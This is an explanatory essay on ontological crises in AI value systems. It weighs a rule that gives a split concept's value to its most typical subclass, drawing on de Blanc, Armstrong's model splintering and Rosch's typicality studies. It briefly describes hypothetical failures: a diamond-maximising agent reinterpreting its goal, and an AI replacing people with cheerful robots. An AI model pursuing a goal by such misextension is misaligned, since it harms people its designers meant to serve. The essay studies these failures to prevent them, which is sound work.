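# Letting the Central Subclass Inherit a Value When Its Concept Splits

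## What does it mean for a valued concept to split?

In artificial intelligence, an ontology is the set of concepts of objects, properties and states that a system uses to model the world. A system's goal usually refers to these concepts. For example, an agent that makes diamonds needs some representation of diamond. Ontologies change as systems learn, and a concept splits when a system starts to distinguish two or more subclasses within what it had treated as one class. If the system valued the old class, it must then determine which subclasses still have value, and how much.

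One possible answer is the central-subclass rule, which gives the whole value to the subclass most central to the old concept. That could be the subclass that best matches the concept's prototype, the summary or best example against which members count as more or less typical. It could be the subclass the old concept referred to, and on some theories the history of a term's use fixes its reference. Or it could be the most natural subclass, the one that most closely follows real divisions in the world rather than being an arbitrary grouping. Whether any of these criteria can determine which subclass inherits the value depends on how the split affects the goal.

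### When a goal loses its terms

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) describes the general problem. An agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to each state in its model. The agent then replaces the model with a better one. The old function assigns no numbers to the new states, so the agent cannot rank its options until it translates the function. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. For this agent, temperature depends on the movement of atoms. A quantum model may contain no atoms among its basic objects, in which case the goal no longer refers to anything in the model.

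One way to avoid this problem is to define the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what it does to the environment. A reward signal is only a proxy for that, and the agent may learn to manipulate it.

De Blanc instead proposed a translation, which he worked out for small models with a finite list of hidden states. He looked for a map φ from the states of the new model, O₁, to those of the old model, O₀. If U is the old utility function, the new one is U∘φ, which gives each new state the utility of the old state it corresponds to. The map is stochastic, so a new state may correspond partly to one old state and partly to another, in which case it receives a weighted average of their utilities.

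To find φ, he added a second map in the opposite direction and required each model to simulate the other as well as possible. Translating a state into the other model, predicting an action's effect there, and translating the result back should give the same answer as predicting the effect directly. The two models' predictions about sensory data should also match. A hill-climbing program searched for the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch, using Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

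In the test case, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares, and its goal is to stand on the rightmost. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, the second square to the old second, and the fourth to the old third. It divided the middle square almost evenly, 0.503 to 0.496, between the old second and third. The right end kept its utility of 1 and every other square received 0, as most people would expect.

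The valued square did not split in this change, so de Blanc never had to divide its value. But his map also covers goals that do require division. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand on the second of its four squares. U∘φ would then assign 1 to the second of the five new squares and about 0.5 to the middle one, because each new state receives value in proportion to how well it corresponds to the old one. A rule that passed the value only to the central successor, here the second square, would give the middle square no value.

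De Blanc called his method ad hoc, and noted that it covers only one class of models and becomes intractable for large ones. It also leaves open when a good translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell prove a theorem about this in *Natural Latents* (2025). They consider two agents that make the same predictions about some observables but explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's hidden variable must account for everything the observables have in common, so that the observables are independent once its value is known. The first agent can be sure that its variable is a function of the second agent's, whatever the second agent's is, exactly when the first agent's variable can also be worked out from each observable alone. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. It can be worked out from any one chunk of the gas, and once it is known, the fine details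 of that chunk carry no further information about a distant one. If the conditions nearly hold, the second agent's variable nearly determines the first's.

This is reassuring about whether old concepts survive in new models, but it helps less with values, because a function can send many inputs to one output. Carbon-12, carbon-13 and carbon-14, for example, all map to "carbon". An agent could therefore recover its old category exactly and still have no instructions on how to treat the subclasses.

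### Diamonds and isotopes

Carbon is the stock example. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, imagines an agent whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. This goal is attractive because it looks crisp, so nobody has to worry about conveying complicated human values.

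Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. Their agent represents carbon as a basic type of object, type 6, and measures diamond by counting the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others. Then the agent finds evidence of nuclear physics. If it can entertain only hypotheses in which atoms are basic, it will explain the evidence by positing an enormous computer, made of basic atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and feeds the results to the agent's sensors. It will then try to make diamond in the world outside the simulation. A sensible agent would conclude that a carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons all along, and keep making diamond. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and lists a general formula for it as an open problem.

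Every carbon atom has six protons, but the number of neutrons varies. Carbon-12 has six neutrons, carbon-13 has seven and carbon-14 has eight. IUPAC, the international chemists' union, recommends a ratio of carbon-13 to carbon-12 of 0.011113 in *The isotopic composition of VPDB*, a notice about the reference standard for carbon measurements. That ratio means about 98.9% carbon-12 and 1.1% carbon-13. The proportions vary slightly between natural sources, and *Carbon*, from the union's commission on atomic weights (CIAAW), gives a range of 98.84% to 99.04% for carbon-12. Carbon-14 is radioactive and too scarce to significantly affect the element's atomic weight.

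The old goal did not specify a number of neutrons, so its wording fits several new goals equally well. The agent could count every atom with six protons, only carbon-12, or carbon-12 in full and other carbon isotopes at less than full value. The choice matters even for an ordinary diamond, because "carbon" occurs twice in the goal, once for the atom and once for its neighbours. If the isotopes are distributed randomly in the crystal, the chance that an atom and its four neighbours are all carbon-12 is 0.989⁵, or about 94.6%. An agent that reads "carbon" as "carbon-12" throughout would therefore exclude more than 5% of the atoms inside a diamond, all of which it used to count in full. It would also have a reason to separate isotopes before making anything.

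Programmers can close the gap by stipulating a definition. One on Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* page treats any nucleus with six protons and "any number of neutrons" as carbon. But only someone who already knows about neutrons can write that clause, and the difficulty comes from discoveries nobody has made yet.

The entry on ontology identification treats the isotope question as partly a question of value, and likens it to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. It also suggests that one might separate out a more formal part of the problem: how the agent would redefine carbon as carbon-12 if no other isotope existed, how it could rebind its goal to "at least C12", and how it could spot the doubtful cases and ask about them. Because of the words "at least", rebinding the goal this way is much more modest than applying the central-subclass rule. It gives the agent one clear case to work with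 and doesn't yet commit it on the other isotopes, whereas the central-subclass rule commits it to treating them as worthless.

### Refinement and refactoring

Few valued concepts start with a definition as precise as diamond's. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) hold in *Concept Extrapolation* that, outside mathematics, human concepts refer to collections of correlated features. They call it "model splintering" when those features stop occurring together. Death is their main example. Before the twentieth century, a stopped heart went together with permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain, and it served as the definition of death because it was easy to check. Surgeons then learned to stop a heart and restart it, so a police AI using the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons.

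Stuart Armstrong, one of the primer's four authors, formalizes the idea by writing a model as M = {F, E, Q}. F is a set of features, such as colour, pressure or mass. E is the set of environments, which are the combinations of feature values for which the model is valid. Q is a probability distribution over those environments, used to predict how likely some facts are given others.

A second model, M∗ = {F∗, E∗, Q∗}, is a refinement of M if it covers everything that M covered and does at least as well by some standard, such as accuracy or simplicity. A map q takes fine-grained environments to their coarse counterparts in M. For example, the ideal gas law treats all gases alike, and the van der Waals equation improves on it by including the volume that the molecules occupy, which differs from gas to gas. Here q discards the extra number, so a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen at the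 same temperature and pressure both map to "a litre of gas". The finer model may also contain environments with no counterpart in M, so Armstrong writes E∗₀ for the part of E∗ on which q is defined.

Now let R be a reward function on the old model. A refactoring of R is a reward function R∗ on the finer model such that

R∗(e∗) = R(q(e∗)) for every e∗ in E∗₀.

Under this equation, every old situation keeps the reward it had before. The equation has the same form as de Blanc's U∘φ, but with a definite map instead of a probabilistic one. It imposes no constraint outside E∗₀.

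Armstrong illustrates the consequences with a factory-sorting example from Eliezer Yudkowsky. The factory handles red cubes, which are smooth and stay dark at night, and blue eggs, which are furry and glow. The original model tracks colour and texture, and the reward is the number of red objects. A finer model adds shape and glow. Counting red objects is still a refactoring of the reward, but so is counting smooth objects, cubes or dark objects. So is any weighted sum of these four counts whose weights add up to one, even if some weights are negative. For example, a reward of one point per cube, half a point each for smoothness and darkness, and minus one point for redness matches the original reward on every ordinary object in the factory.

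| Object | Count red | Count smooth | Equal mixture of all four | Cube + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, smooth, dark cube (familiar) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue, furry, glowing egg (familiar) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, furry, dark cube (unfamiliar) | 1 | 0 | ¾ | ½ |
| Blue, smooth, dark cube (unfamiliar) | 0 | 1 | ¾ | 2 |

Checking the familiar objects cannot distinguish the four columns. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help much either, because there is always a refactoring that counts red objects except for one particular object. Armstrong therefore considers only "natural" refactorings, roughly those one can state simply, and says that a refinement splinters a reward when more than one natural refactoring remains and they disagree. He admits that this definition depends heavily on what "simply" means. He also sketches an additional reward for keeping the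 world close to typical situations.

The order in which an agent learns things also affects whether it has to decide how to apply a split concept. Suppose that in training all red things are cubes and all cubes are red, while in the wider world colour and shape vary independently. An agent that can see only colour goes out into the world and counts red things. If it later learns to see shape, it has nothing to decide, because it has already been counting red eggs and ignoring blue cubes. A second agent learns to see shape while still in training, so when it meets its first red egg, it has to choose whether to count it. Both agents had the same training and end up with the same model. Armstrong advises looking for splintering by comparing the current model with the model of the training environment, and skipping whatever came in between.

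### Old subclasses and new ones

Unlike the furry red cube, carbon-13 was present all along. Every natural diamond the agent had counted contained some, and the agent gave those atoms full credit because it could not tell them apart from the rest. Nothing like the furry cube had turned up when the reward took shape.

Armstrong's equation requires R∗ to give carbon-12 and carbon-13 atoms in a diamond the same reward, because q maps both to the old "carbon atom in a diamond". A reward function that keeps carbon-12 and drops carbon-13 therefore does not count as a refactoring of the old goal. Giving both subclasses the same reward seems plainly right in one of Armstrong's own examples, where the finer model divides what the old model called "red" into "red" and "reddish-purple". The reward for red objects becomes a reward for both red and reddish-purple objects, without any splintering.

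The equation does not constrain the value of a new subclass such as the furry cube, because the furry cube lies outside E∗₀. Giving it full value, half value or none is equally consistent with the agent's past. A patient whose heart stops during surgery and who later walks out of hospital also belongs to a new subclass, because the old concept of death formed when there were no such patients.

Sometimes the distinction applies only once we say exactly what is being sorted. In December 2024, the UK Atomic Energy Authority's *Diamonds are forever* announced the first carbon-14 diamond, which the Authority and the University of Bristol had made as a long-lasting battery. The diamond was new, although carbon-14 atoms were not. A diamond-making agent might well care whether a diamond is made of carbon-14, since carbon-14 decays into nitrogen with a half-life of about 5,700 years. An agent that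 had valued diamond before 2024 would have no experience of such an object, however much it had learned about ordinary diamonds with their 1.1% carbon-13.

When a subclass is new, the central-subclass rule withholds a value that the agent never had occasion to assign, which conflicts with no past reward, but when the agent had already encountered members of the subclass, the rule takes away a value that the agent repeatedly assigned to them. A defender can answer that the agent valued carbon-12 all along and mistook carbon-13 for it. That may be true, but past rewards cannot establish it, because the agent gave both isotopes the same reward.

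## What does the rule say, and how does it choose a subclass?

The central-subclass rule applies when a system values every case of a concept C at v and C then splits. The system lists the subclasses it can now tell apart, scores each for centrality, and attaches v to the one with the highest score. The parts of this procedure come from different authors, none of whom defends the procedure as a whole.

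Armstrong suggested something close to this rule in a podcast interview, Filan's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). He mentioned using "the modal solution at each point" to extend a concept after it splits, which presumably means taking the most likely extension every time. He also listed several other methods, such as relying on human feedback, and said that nobody yet knew which would work best.

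He also doubted that a concept always has a single heir. Energy had one when physics moved from Newton to relativity. Temperature had at least two: the physicist's quantity, which relates energy to entropy, and the sensation of feeling hot or cold. A procedure that takes the highest score will pick one of these even if the scores are almost equal. Requiring the winner to lead by some margin would help, but someone would have to choose the margin.

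### Which subclasses go on the list

Two systems with the same training could split the same concept differently, because the result depends on the list, and the list depends on what each system happens to encounter. Armstrong's example is a classifier that learns from pictures of two digits, one above the other. A zero above a zero is labeled "zero", and a one above a one is labeled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any stroke of either digit would sort the pictures equally well. The useful division is between top and bottom if the classifier later encounters zeros above ones, but between left and right if it encounters digits whose left and right halves don't match.

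Filan raised a harder case, the Bitcoin blockchain. This public ledger gets longer practically every day, so one can divide any concept into cases from before and after it reached a given length. Armstrong agreed that concepts splinter constantly, but he would ignore a division like this one unless a person's preferences or behaviour suggested that it mattered.

The central-subclass rule needs such a filter because, in its strict form, every application removes some of the cases the value covers. If each split left the value with half of its remaining cases, ten splits would leave it with fewer than one in a thousand of the original cases.

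### Three scores for centrality

A subclass's typicality is how good its members are, on average, as examples of C. A researcher could estimate it by asking people to rate examples, or by measuring how close each example is to the prototype in a network's internal representation. The typicality score does not show whether people value the most typical cases most.

The second score is a subclass's share of the past cases that produced the concept. For a trained network, this is the subclass's share of the training examples, provided someone can sort them by subclass afterward. Share is a rough stand-in for causal dominance, which the philosopher Gareth Evans used to explain what names refer to. Unlike typicality scores, shares add up to one, so dividing a subclass always gives each part a lower score than the whole had.

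Naturalness is the hardest of the three to quantify. One way is to use the conditions that Wentworth and Lorell set for translating hidden variables between models. Each subclass has a yes-or-no variable for whether a case belongs to it. The subclass scores well if this variable can be worked out from any single observed feature of a case, and if the features are independent of one another once the variable is known. Wentworth and Lorell note that interesting variables usually meet such conditions only approximately, so a subclass could score higher the more closely its variable meets them.

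They do not propose this as a way to assign values, and it would not always work as one. If C splits into exactly two subclasses and the system looks only at cases of C, the two subclasses always tie, because "belongs to S₁" and "does not belong to S₁" are the same variable with the labels swapped. The score can show that the division is natural, but it can't determine which subclass should inherit the value.

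### Exclusive and default versions

Once the rule has chosen the central subclass, its two versions treat the other subclasses differently. In the exclusive version, only the central subclass keeps the value. In the default version, the central subclass certainly keeps it, and whether the others do remains undecided. Arbital's "at least C12" is an example of the default version.

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* has a different default, in which whatever a valued thing turns out to be made of inherits its value unless there is a reason against it. For example, people who valued warmth for its own sake should keep valuing it after they learn that heat is disordered kinetic energy. The entry then supposes that these people had grouped the heat of chili peppers with the heat of a fireplace. They might conclude that there are two physical kinds of valuable warm thing, in which case both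 inherit the value. But if the discovery changes how they feel about chili peppers and fireplaces, it is less obvious what should inherit it. The fireplace gets no priority in either case merely for being the more typical source of heat.

A system that follows the default version still has to act while some values are undecided. Say a central case is worth 10 and an undecided case is worth anything from 0 to 10. The system can prefer two central cases to one undecided case. It can't rank one central case against three undecided ones, because the three are worth more only if each is worth more than 3⅓, and the system doesn't know whether that's true.

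When several interpretations of a goal remain, Arbital recommends that the system ask the programmers instead of optimising a probability-weighted mixture, especially if the interpretations call for different strategies. But the system's concept of a programmer may also change. If it represented programmers as things made of carbon atoms, and its new physics contains only quantum fields, it may be unable to identify them.

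A system can also make only central cases of a concept without deciding that the rest are worthless. The entry *conservative concept* describes showing a system five burritos and five other things. The system learns a simple rule that counts as few things as possible as burritos. If the examples were instead the numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19, "odd numbers" would be a simple rule, and "odd numbers between 3 and 19" would be nearly as simple and more conservative. A list of just those four numbers would be more conservative still, but it wouldn't be simple and would leave nothing new to make. The hope is that a sixth burrito made under such a rule will be safe to eat even though nobody listed every poison in advance.

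This rule limits what the system produces but gives it no reason to destroy an unusual burrito that someone else made. The exclusive version of the central-subclass rule changes what the system values, so the system would give up any number of excluded cases for one more central case.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a system values friendship at 10 per case, then learns to distinguish friendships in person, by text and with an AI companion. The numbers in the table are invented.

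| Kind of friendship | Typicality | Share of training cases | Value under exclusive version, by typicality | Value under exclusive version, by share | Value under refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 0.9 | 0.35 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| By text | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| With an AI companion | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Average over the old mixture | | | 3.5 | 5.5 | 10 |

Typicality selects friendship in person, and share selects friendship by text. "The central subclass" therefore has no definite meaning until someone chooses a score.

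Share also depends on how finely the system divides its cases. Suppose it separates text friendships between people who have met (0.30 of the training cases) from those between people who have not (0.25). Friendship in person, at 0.35, now has the largest share and inherits everything, even though the training cases have not changed. Typicality is less sensitive to this because it is an average, though a narrower group, such as friends since childhood, could still score higher than friendship in person as a whole.

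The averages in the last row weight each value by its share of the training cases. If the system selects by typicality, the average is 0.35 × 10 = 3.5, and if it selects by share, it is 0.55 × 10 = 5.5. In the default version with typicality, the average could be anywhere from 3.5 to 10, depending on how the system settles the undecided values.

These differences would change what the system does. With the exclusive version and typicality, it would end 55 text friendships to create one in-person friendship and count the result as a gain of 10, although by its old values the result would be a loss of 540.

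### The conflict with refactoring

A refactoring preserves old rewards. All three kinds of friendship occurred in training and each earned 10, so a refactoring must still give each 10, but the exclusive version gives two of them 0. The exclusive version conflicts with refactoring whenever the old reward gave some value to members of another subclass. If AI companions had appeared only after training, excluding only them would have caused no conflict.

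Armstrong does tolerate small errors in what he calls a natural refactoring, which could make some exclusive rules acceptable. An agent that counts only carbon-12 withholds value from about 1% of carbon atoms, and a lenient standard might allow that. The friendship system's error is not small by any reasonable standard, because the system withholds value from 65% of its old cases if it selects by typicality and from 45% if it selects by share.

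If the system raised the value of the winner, so that each in-person friendship were worth about 28.6 instead of 10, the average over the old mixture would return to 10.

That would satisfy a weaker condition in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025). The paper models an agent that refines its values by splitting an act A into two finer acts, "A with B₁" and "A with B₂". The agent does not know in advance what it will learn, and one of the finer acts may turn out better than the other. But the model does not allow the agent to expect, before the split, that an act will prove better or worse than its current estimate. The exclusive version breaks the analogous condition for kinds of thing. An agent that planned to follow it could predict that the average value of its old cases would fall as soon as it learned to tell them apart, so its present values would give it a reason not to learn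 the distinction.

Raising the winner's value removes the predictable fall in the average, but it doesn't produce a refactoring, because refactoring compares rewards case by case. Each text friendship still drops from 10 to 0, and each in-person friendship nearly triples in value.

Franklin and colleagues use "value extrapolation" to mean extending a value to new situations so that it stays valid under a new model of the world. The exclusive version of the rule also removes value from old cases, which this definition does not cover. Its defenders have to show that typicality, share or naturalness can identify which old rewards were mistakes.

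### Armstrong's reward for typical situations

The nearest formal precedent for favouring central cases is Armstrong's feature-preserving reward, which he meant to fix a gap in what a reward function learns from training. Suppose an AI learns to tell happy humans from sad ones. Neither group includes robots, so nothing in training makes the reward depend on whether someone is a robot. The AI might then replace everyone with cheerful humanoid robots.

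Armstrong's remedy is to penalise situations unlike those in training. Let Q(e) be the probability of a situation e under the training model. The penalty is

R_M(e) = log Q(e).

The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, and it falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Armstrong then combines the penalty with the training reward R:

(max R − R(e)) · log Q(e).

The first factor is how far the situation falls short of the best reward available in training. He offers this as one of many possible definitions, and suggests grouping similar situations and setting a lower bound on the logarithm.

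If a situation earns the maximum reward, the formula's first factor is zero, so the penalty is zero however strange the situation is. Every friendship in the example earns the maximum of 10, so the penalty is zero for all three kinds and does not distinguish them.

The effect of such a penalty is easier to see in a plain sum, R + log Q. If Q is each kind's share of the training cases and the logarithm is natural, friendship by text scores 9.4, friendship in person 8.95 and friendship with an AI companion 7.7. No score drops to zero, so this is much milder than the exclusive version. The scores rank the kinds by share rather than by how well they exemplify friendship, because a "typical" situation in Armstrong's sense is a probable one. Log Q therefore doesn't support the view that friendship in person is the best example of friendship.

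Armstrong judged his reward "almost certainly too restrictive to be of use". If time is one of the features, every situation after training is untypical, and the AI can't do anything without a penalty. If everyone in the training set shares some feature, the reward penalises people who lack it.

Armstrong had seen a similar problem in an earlier proposal for a system that learns only from positive examples, such as good burritos. The system forms a probability distribution over possible burritos but can make only some of them. The less likely a burrito drawn from the distribution is to be one the system can make, the higher the measure of "unnaturalness." Armstrong objected that this measure may tolerate the wrong differences. If the distribution includes some burritos with metal in them, the measure may permit metal as merely unusual. If all the examples have the same level of radioactivity,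 it can rule out normal burritos with a different level.

Armstrong suggested two ways to loosen the feature-preserving reward. Programmers could add more positive examples, such as humans, and more negative ones, such as robots, so that the ordinary reward reflects the difference. They could also name features that may vary without penalty. For example, a medical AI that has seen only healthy people could treat good digestion and brain activity as separable, and concentrate on the brain. Both remedies require someone to judge which differences matter, and log Q was supposed to supply some of that judgement.

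Instead of favouring the central subclass, a system could extend the value to all the subclasses, divide it among them, consult the purpose the value served, ask a person, or act cautiously. One cautious option is the "conservative mix" of extrapolations that *reward splintering for ai design* suggests for cases where even our preferences about our preferences are ambiguous.

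## Is the most typical subclass the one that was valued?

The typicality scores in the friendship example were invented, but psychologists have collected real ones since the 1970s. Prototype theory, which grew out of those scores, is the most obvious support for the central-subclass rule. According to the theory, people organise a concept around its clearest cases, and other things belong to it because they resemble those cases, not because they meet a definition. If so, a value attached to a concept might seem to belong mainly to the clearest cases.

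### How psychologists measure typicality

In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, Eleanor Rosch (1975) asked students to rate members of ten everyday categories, such as birds, fruit and furniture, on a seven-point scale. The ratings measured how well each item fitted their "idea or image" of what the category's name means. Students rated robins as very good examples of birds and penguins as poor ones, although everyone knows that a penguin is a bird.

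Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tried to explain these differences. They started from Ludwig Wittgenstein's suggestion that the things a word covers may have no feature in common, as long as each shares some features with others. They took 20 items from each of six categories and asked 400 students to list the attributes of six items each, with 90 seconds per item, so 20 students described each item. Two judges then deleted plainly false attributes and credited items with attributes that students had listed for other items but overlooked for these.

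The researchers gave each attribute a weight equal to the number of items in the category that had it. An item's family-resemblance score is the sum of the weights of its attributes:

F(i) = Σ n(a), over every attribute a that item i has.

An attribute shared by 12 of the 20 items adds 12 points to the score of each of those 12. Rosch and Mervis ranked the items by this score and compared the ranking with the typicality ratings.

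| Category | Most and least typical item | Correlation of family resemblance with typicality | Attributes shared by the five most typical items | Attributes shared by the five least typical items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | Chair, telephone | 0.88 | 13 | 2 |
| Vehicle | Car, elevator | 0.92 | 36 | 2 |
| Fruit | Orange, olive | 0.85 | 16 | 0 |
| Weapon | Gun, screwdriver | 0.94 | 9 | 0 |
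| Vegetable | Peas, rice | 0.84 | 3 | 0 |
| Clothing | Pants, necklace | 0.91 | 21 | 0 |

No category had more than one attribute shared by all 20 items. People who heard about the experiment still insisted there must be many. Rosch and Mervis suggested that people think of the best examples when they hear a category's name, and the best examples do have a lot in common.

The pattern also held for pictures of more specific things, with correlations from 0.69 for lamps to 0.94 for cars. The researchers could only measure correlations with everyday categories, so they also made up categories of letter strings, in which they could control the overlap. Strings that shared more letters with the rest of their category were easier to learn and quicker to identify, and people rated them as more typical.

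These results show that typicality is real and measurable, but they are awkward for the central-subclass rule. A chair is typical furniture largely because it shares features with sofas, desks and beds, so its high score depends on items that the exclusive version of the rule would strip of value. Suppose four items have the attributes AB, BC, CD and DE. Their scores are 3, 4, 4 and 3, so the middle two tie. If DE is removed, the scores become 3, 4 and 3, and BC has the highest score alone, even though its attributes are the same and nobody cares about it more than before.

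Rosch and Mervis also told their raters that the judgement had "nothing to do with how well you like the thing". Someone might prefer to own a Pekinese and still think a retriever is a more typical dog. The ratings therefore cannot show by themselves that people value typical members more.

### Models that keep every case

Prototype theories usually assume that people store some summary of a category, whereas exemplar models assume that they store individual cases. In the context model, which Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer published in 1978, a person classifies a new thing by comparing it with all the stored cases. The model compares two cases feature by feature, scoring 1 for a match and less than 1 for a mismatch, and multiplies the scores. Two cases that differ in several ways therefore count as very dissimilar. Robert Nosofsky later generalised the model so that similarity falls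 exponentially with distance in a space of features. In both versions, the chance of calling something a bird is its total similarity to stored birds divided by its total similarity to the stored cases in all the competing categories, birds included.

Exemplar models also predict that robins will seem more typical than penguins, because a robin resembles more of the birds that most people remember. But these models have no prototype to define "the central subclass". The closest equivalent is the subclass whose members have the highest total similarity to the stored cases.

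That measure depends on frequency as well as resemblance. Suppose a system has stored 100 friendships in the same proportions as before: 35 in person, 55 by text and 10 with AI companions. Suppose also that two friendships of the same kind have a similarity of 1, and two of different kinds 0.5. The total similarity of an in-person friendship to the stored ones is then 35 + 0.5 × 65 = 67.5, compared with 77.5 for one by text and 55 for one with an AI companion. Friendships by text score highest only because the system has stored more of them.

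A system of this sort might not need an inheriting subclass. It could store a value with each case and estimate the value of a new case as an average weighted by similarity. All 100 stored friendships were worth 10, so any weighted average of them is also 10, and all three kinds of friendship keep their full value. Values fall only if the system also compares friendships with worthless things. Suppose it has stored 20 customer-service chats worth 0, with a similarity of 0.8 to friendship with an AI companion and 0.1 to friendship in person. The estimates fall to about 7.7 for the AI companion and 9.7 for the friend in person. The less typical friendship loses some value because it resembles something worthless, though it loses far less than under the exclusive version.

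### What people had in mind

The best argument for the rule is that people probably form values with a concept's typical members in mind. According to the textbook chapter *5.2 Nature of Categories*, people learn typical members earlier, classify them faster and mention them sooner when listing a category. If someone says that there's a bird in the yard, listeners imagine something like a robin, not an eagle or a turkey. Someone who forms a value about birds is therefore probably thinking of robins. When the concept splits, it seems reasonable to give the value to the birds the person was thinking of.

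This is good evidence about robins. If a town votes to spend money on protecting its birds, we can be confident that the voters meant to include robins. It is much weaker evidence about feral pigeons. Some voters would have included pigeons and some would have objected, but most never thought about them, which isn't the same as deciding to leave them out. The argument therefore supports only the default version of the rule, which would leave the pigeons undecided. The exclusive version also requires the premise that people value only what they picture.

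Sometimes people do mean to exclude things they never pictured. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines asking someone to show the children a game, and the person teaches them to gamble with dice. We would say we hadn't meant that sort of game, even though we hadn't thought of dice when we asked. A defender of the exclusive version could say that the request had always been about typical children's games.

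But untypicality is a poor explanation of what went wrong. If the person had invented a strange game with buckets and string, the children might have loved it and nobody would have complained. Dice are unacceptable because gambling might harm children. A typicality score would reject both games, or accept both if the threshold were low enough.

The argument is also weaker for a system trained by reward than for a person making a request. The reward went to the cases that occurred in training, whether or not they were good examples of the concept. If one in ten rewarded friendships was with an AI companion, the system's value formed partly on those friendships.

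### From robins to ostriches, and back

People also reason from typical members of a category to untypical ones. In three experiments with 404 undergraduates, Rips (1975), in *Inductive judgments about natural categories*, told participants that one species in a category had an unknown disease and asked what proportion of each other species would have it. Hampton and Cannon (2004), in *Category-based Induction*, quote one such question, in which participants suppose that all the rabbits on an island have a new contagious disease and estimate what proportion of the mice have it.

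The students expected a disease to spread more widely when the species known to have it was typical. They would project a disease from robins to ostriches more readily than from ostriches to robins. Rips proposed that people who know little about a new property assume it is distributed like properties they know better. Robins share many familiar properties with other birds, so a new property of robins is probably common among birds too.

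This result suggests that typical members have a special role in reasoning, but it doesn't support the exclusive version of the central-subclass rule. The students extended a property from typical members to others, whereas the exclusive version restricts a property to typical members. A student following that version would hear that the rabbits are ill and conclude that no mice are.

Hampton and Cannon found a second effect that supports the rule somewhat better. Even after accounting for the other species' role, people project a property more readily *to* a typical species, and a separate experiment ruled out mere familiarity as the explanation. If values behaved like diseases, a system sure only about the value of in-person friendship would assign some value to other friendships, and less to the more unusual ones. This resembles dividing the value among the subclasses by degree.

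Even this parallel is loose. The students estimated how many mice were ill, not how ill each mouse was, so a 60% estimate doesn't mean that each case should get 60% of the value. They were also guessing at a fact about the mice. And a system whose concept has just split isn't generalizing from a typical member to the others, because its old value already covered all of them.

### Good examples and full members

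The difference between typicality and membership is clearest where a concept has an exact definition. Sharon Armstrong (a psychologist, not the Stuart Armstrong of the earlier sections), Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman made this point in *What some concepts might not be* (1983). They asked people to rate examples of "odd number", "even number", "female" and "plane geometry figure". The ratings varied by degree, much like those for fruit or vehicles, and people rated some odd numbers as better examples than others. Yet people who gave such ratings also agreed that a number is either odd or not.

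Suppose a teacher promises a child a sticker for every odd number the child finds on a page. The child finds 3 and 447. Most people would call 3 the better example of an odd number, but the child has earned two stickers. A teacher who gave a sticker only for 3, on the grounds that 447 is an untypical odd number, would have broken the promise.

A defender can reply that friendship, death and happiness have no definition like that of "odd number", so typicality may be the best guide available. This reply has some merit. In *Natural categories* (1978), Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg gave 30 Princeton undergraduates 540 pairs of words, each naming a thing and a category, and asked in two separate sessions whether the thing belonged to the category. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, and they gave the same answers both times. They disagreed about things of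 middling typicality, such as bookends, and many changed their minds between sessions.

High typicality is therefore a good sign that something is a clear member, and a cautious system could use it to find the undisputed cases that the default version requires. But the same data don't justify taking value away from everything less typical, since a poor example of a fruit, such as an olive, is still a fruit.

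The gap between the two judgements also appears outside mathematics. *Similarity-Based Categorization and Fuzziness of Natural Categories* (Hampton, 1998) found that a thing's appearance affects its typicality more, while its underlying nature affects its membership more. Something that looks right but has the wrong nature can be fairly typical of a category it doesn't belong to. For the friendship system, an AI companion that imitates a close friend well might score higher on typicality than an awkward pen pal, but whether it is a friend at all could depend on facts that the imitation hides.

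### Averages, ideals and habits

A system guided by typicality must still decide which kind to use. In experiments published in 1985, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou found that people's typicality ratings depend on at least three things: how close an item is to the category's average, which is roughly what Rosch and Mervis measured; how close it is to an ideal; and how often people encounter it as a member of that category.

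In the category "foods to eat on a diet", the ideal food has no calories, the average one has some, and the one dieters eat most often may be neither. Barsalou found that ideals and frequency predicted typicality ratings for categories built around a goal, such as this one, but averages did not. For ordinary categories such as fruit, all three contributed.

A different subclass of friendship could inherit the value under each of the three measures. The average friendship might be a pleasant one with a colleague, the ideal a lifelong bond that few people have, and the most frequent an exchange of messages with someone from school.

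Ideals have the closest connection with what people want, so they seem the natural choice for a defender, but an ideal already depends on a purpose. Nobody can say which food is ideal for a diet without knowing what the diet is for. If the system has enough information about the purpose to identify the ideal, it can use that information to judge the other subclasses directly, and many of them may serve the purpose too. For example, a low-calorie soup is still useful to a dieter even though celery has fewer calories.

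### Whose ratings, and on which day?

In a later review, *The instability of graded structure* (1987), Barsalou examined how far people agree about typicality. Rosch had reported correlations above 0.9, as had Sharon Armstrong and her colleagues. Barsalou pointed out that those figures compare the average ratings of groups. When he compared one person with another, the average correlation was only about 0.50.

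The two figures are compatible. If any two people's ratings correlate at r, the average ratings of two groups of n people should correlate at about

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With r = 0.5 and n = 10, that gives 5 / 5.5, or 0.91. Averaging cancels out individual quirks and leaves what people share, so group ratings can be very stable even when one person's ratings predict another's poorly.

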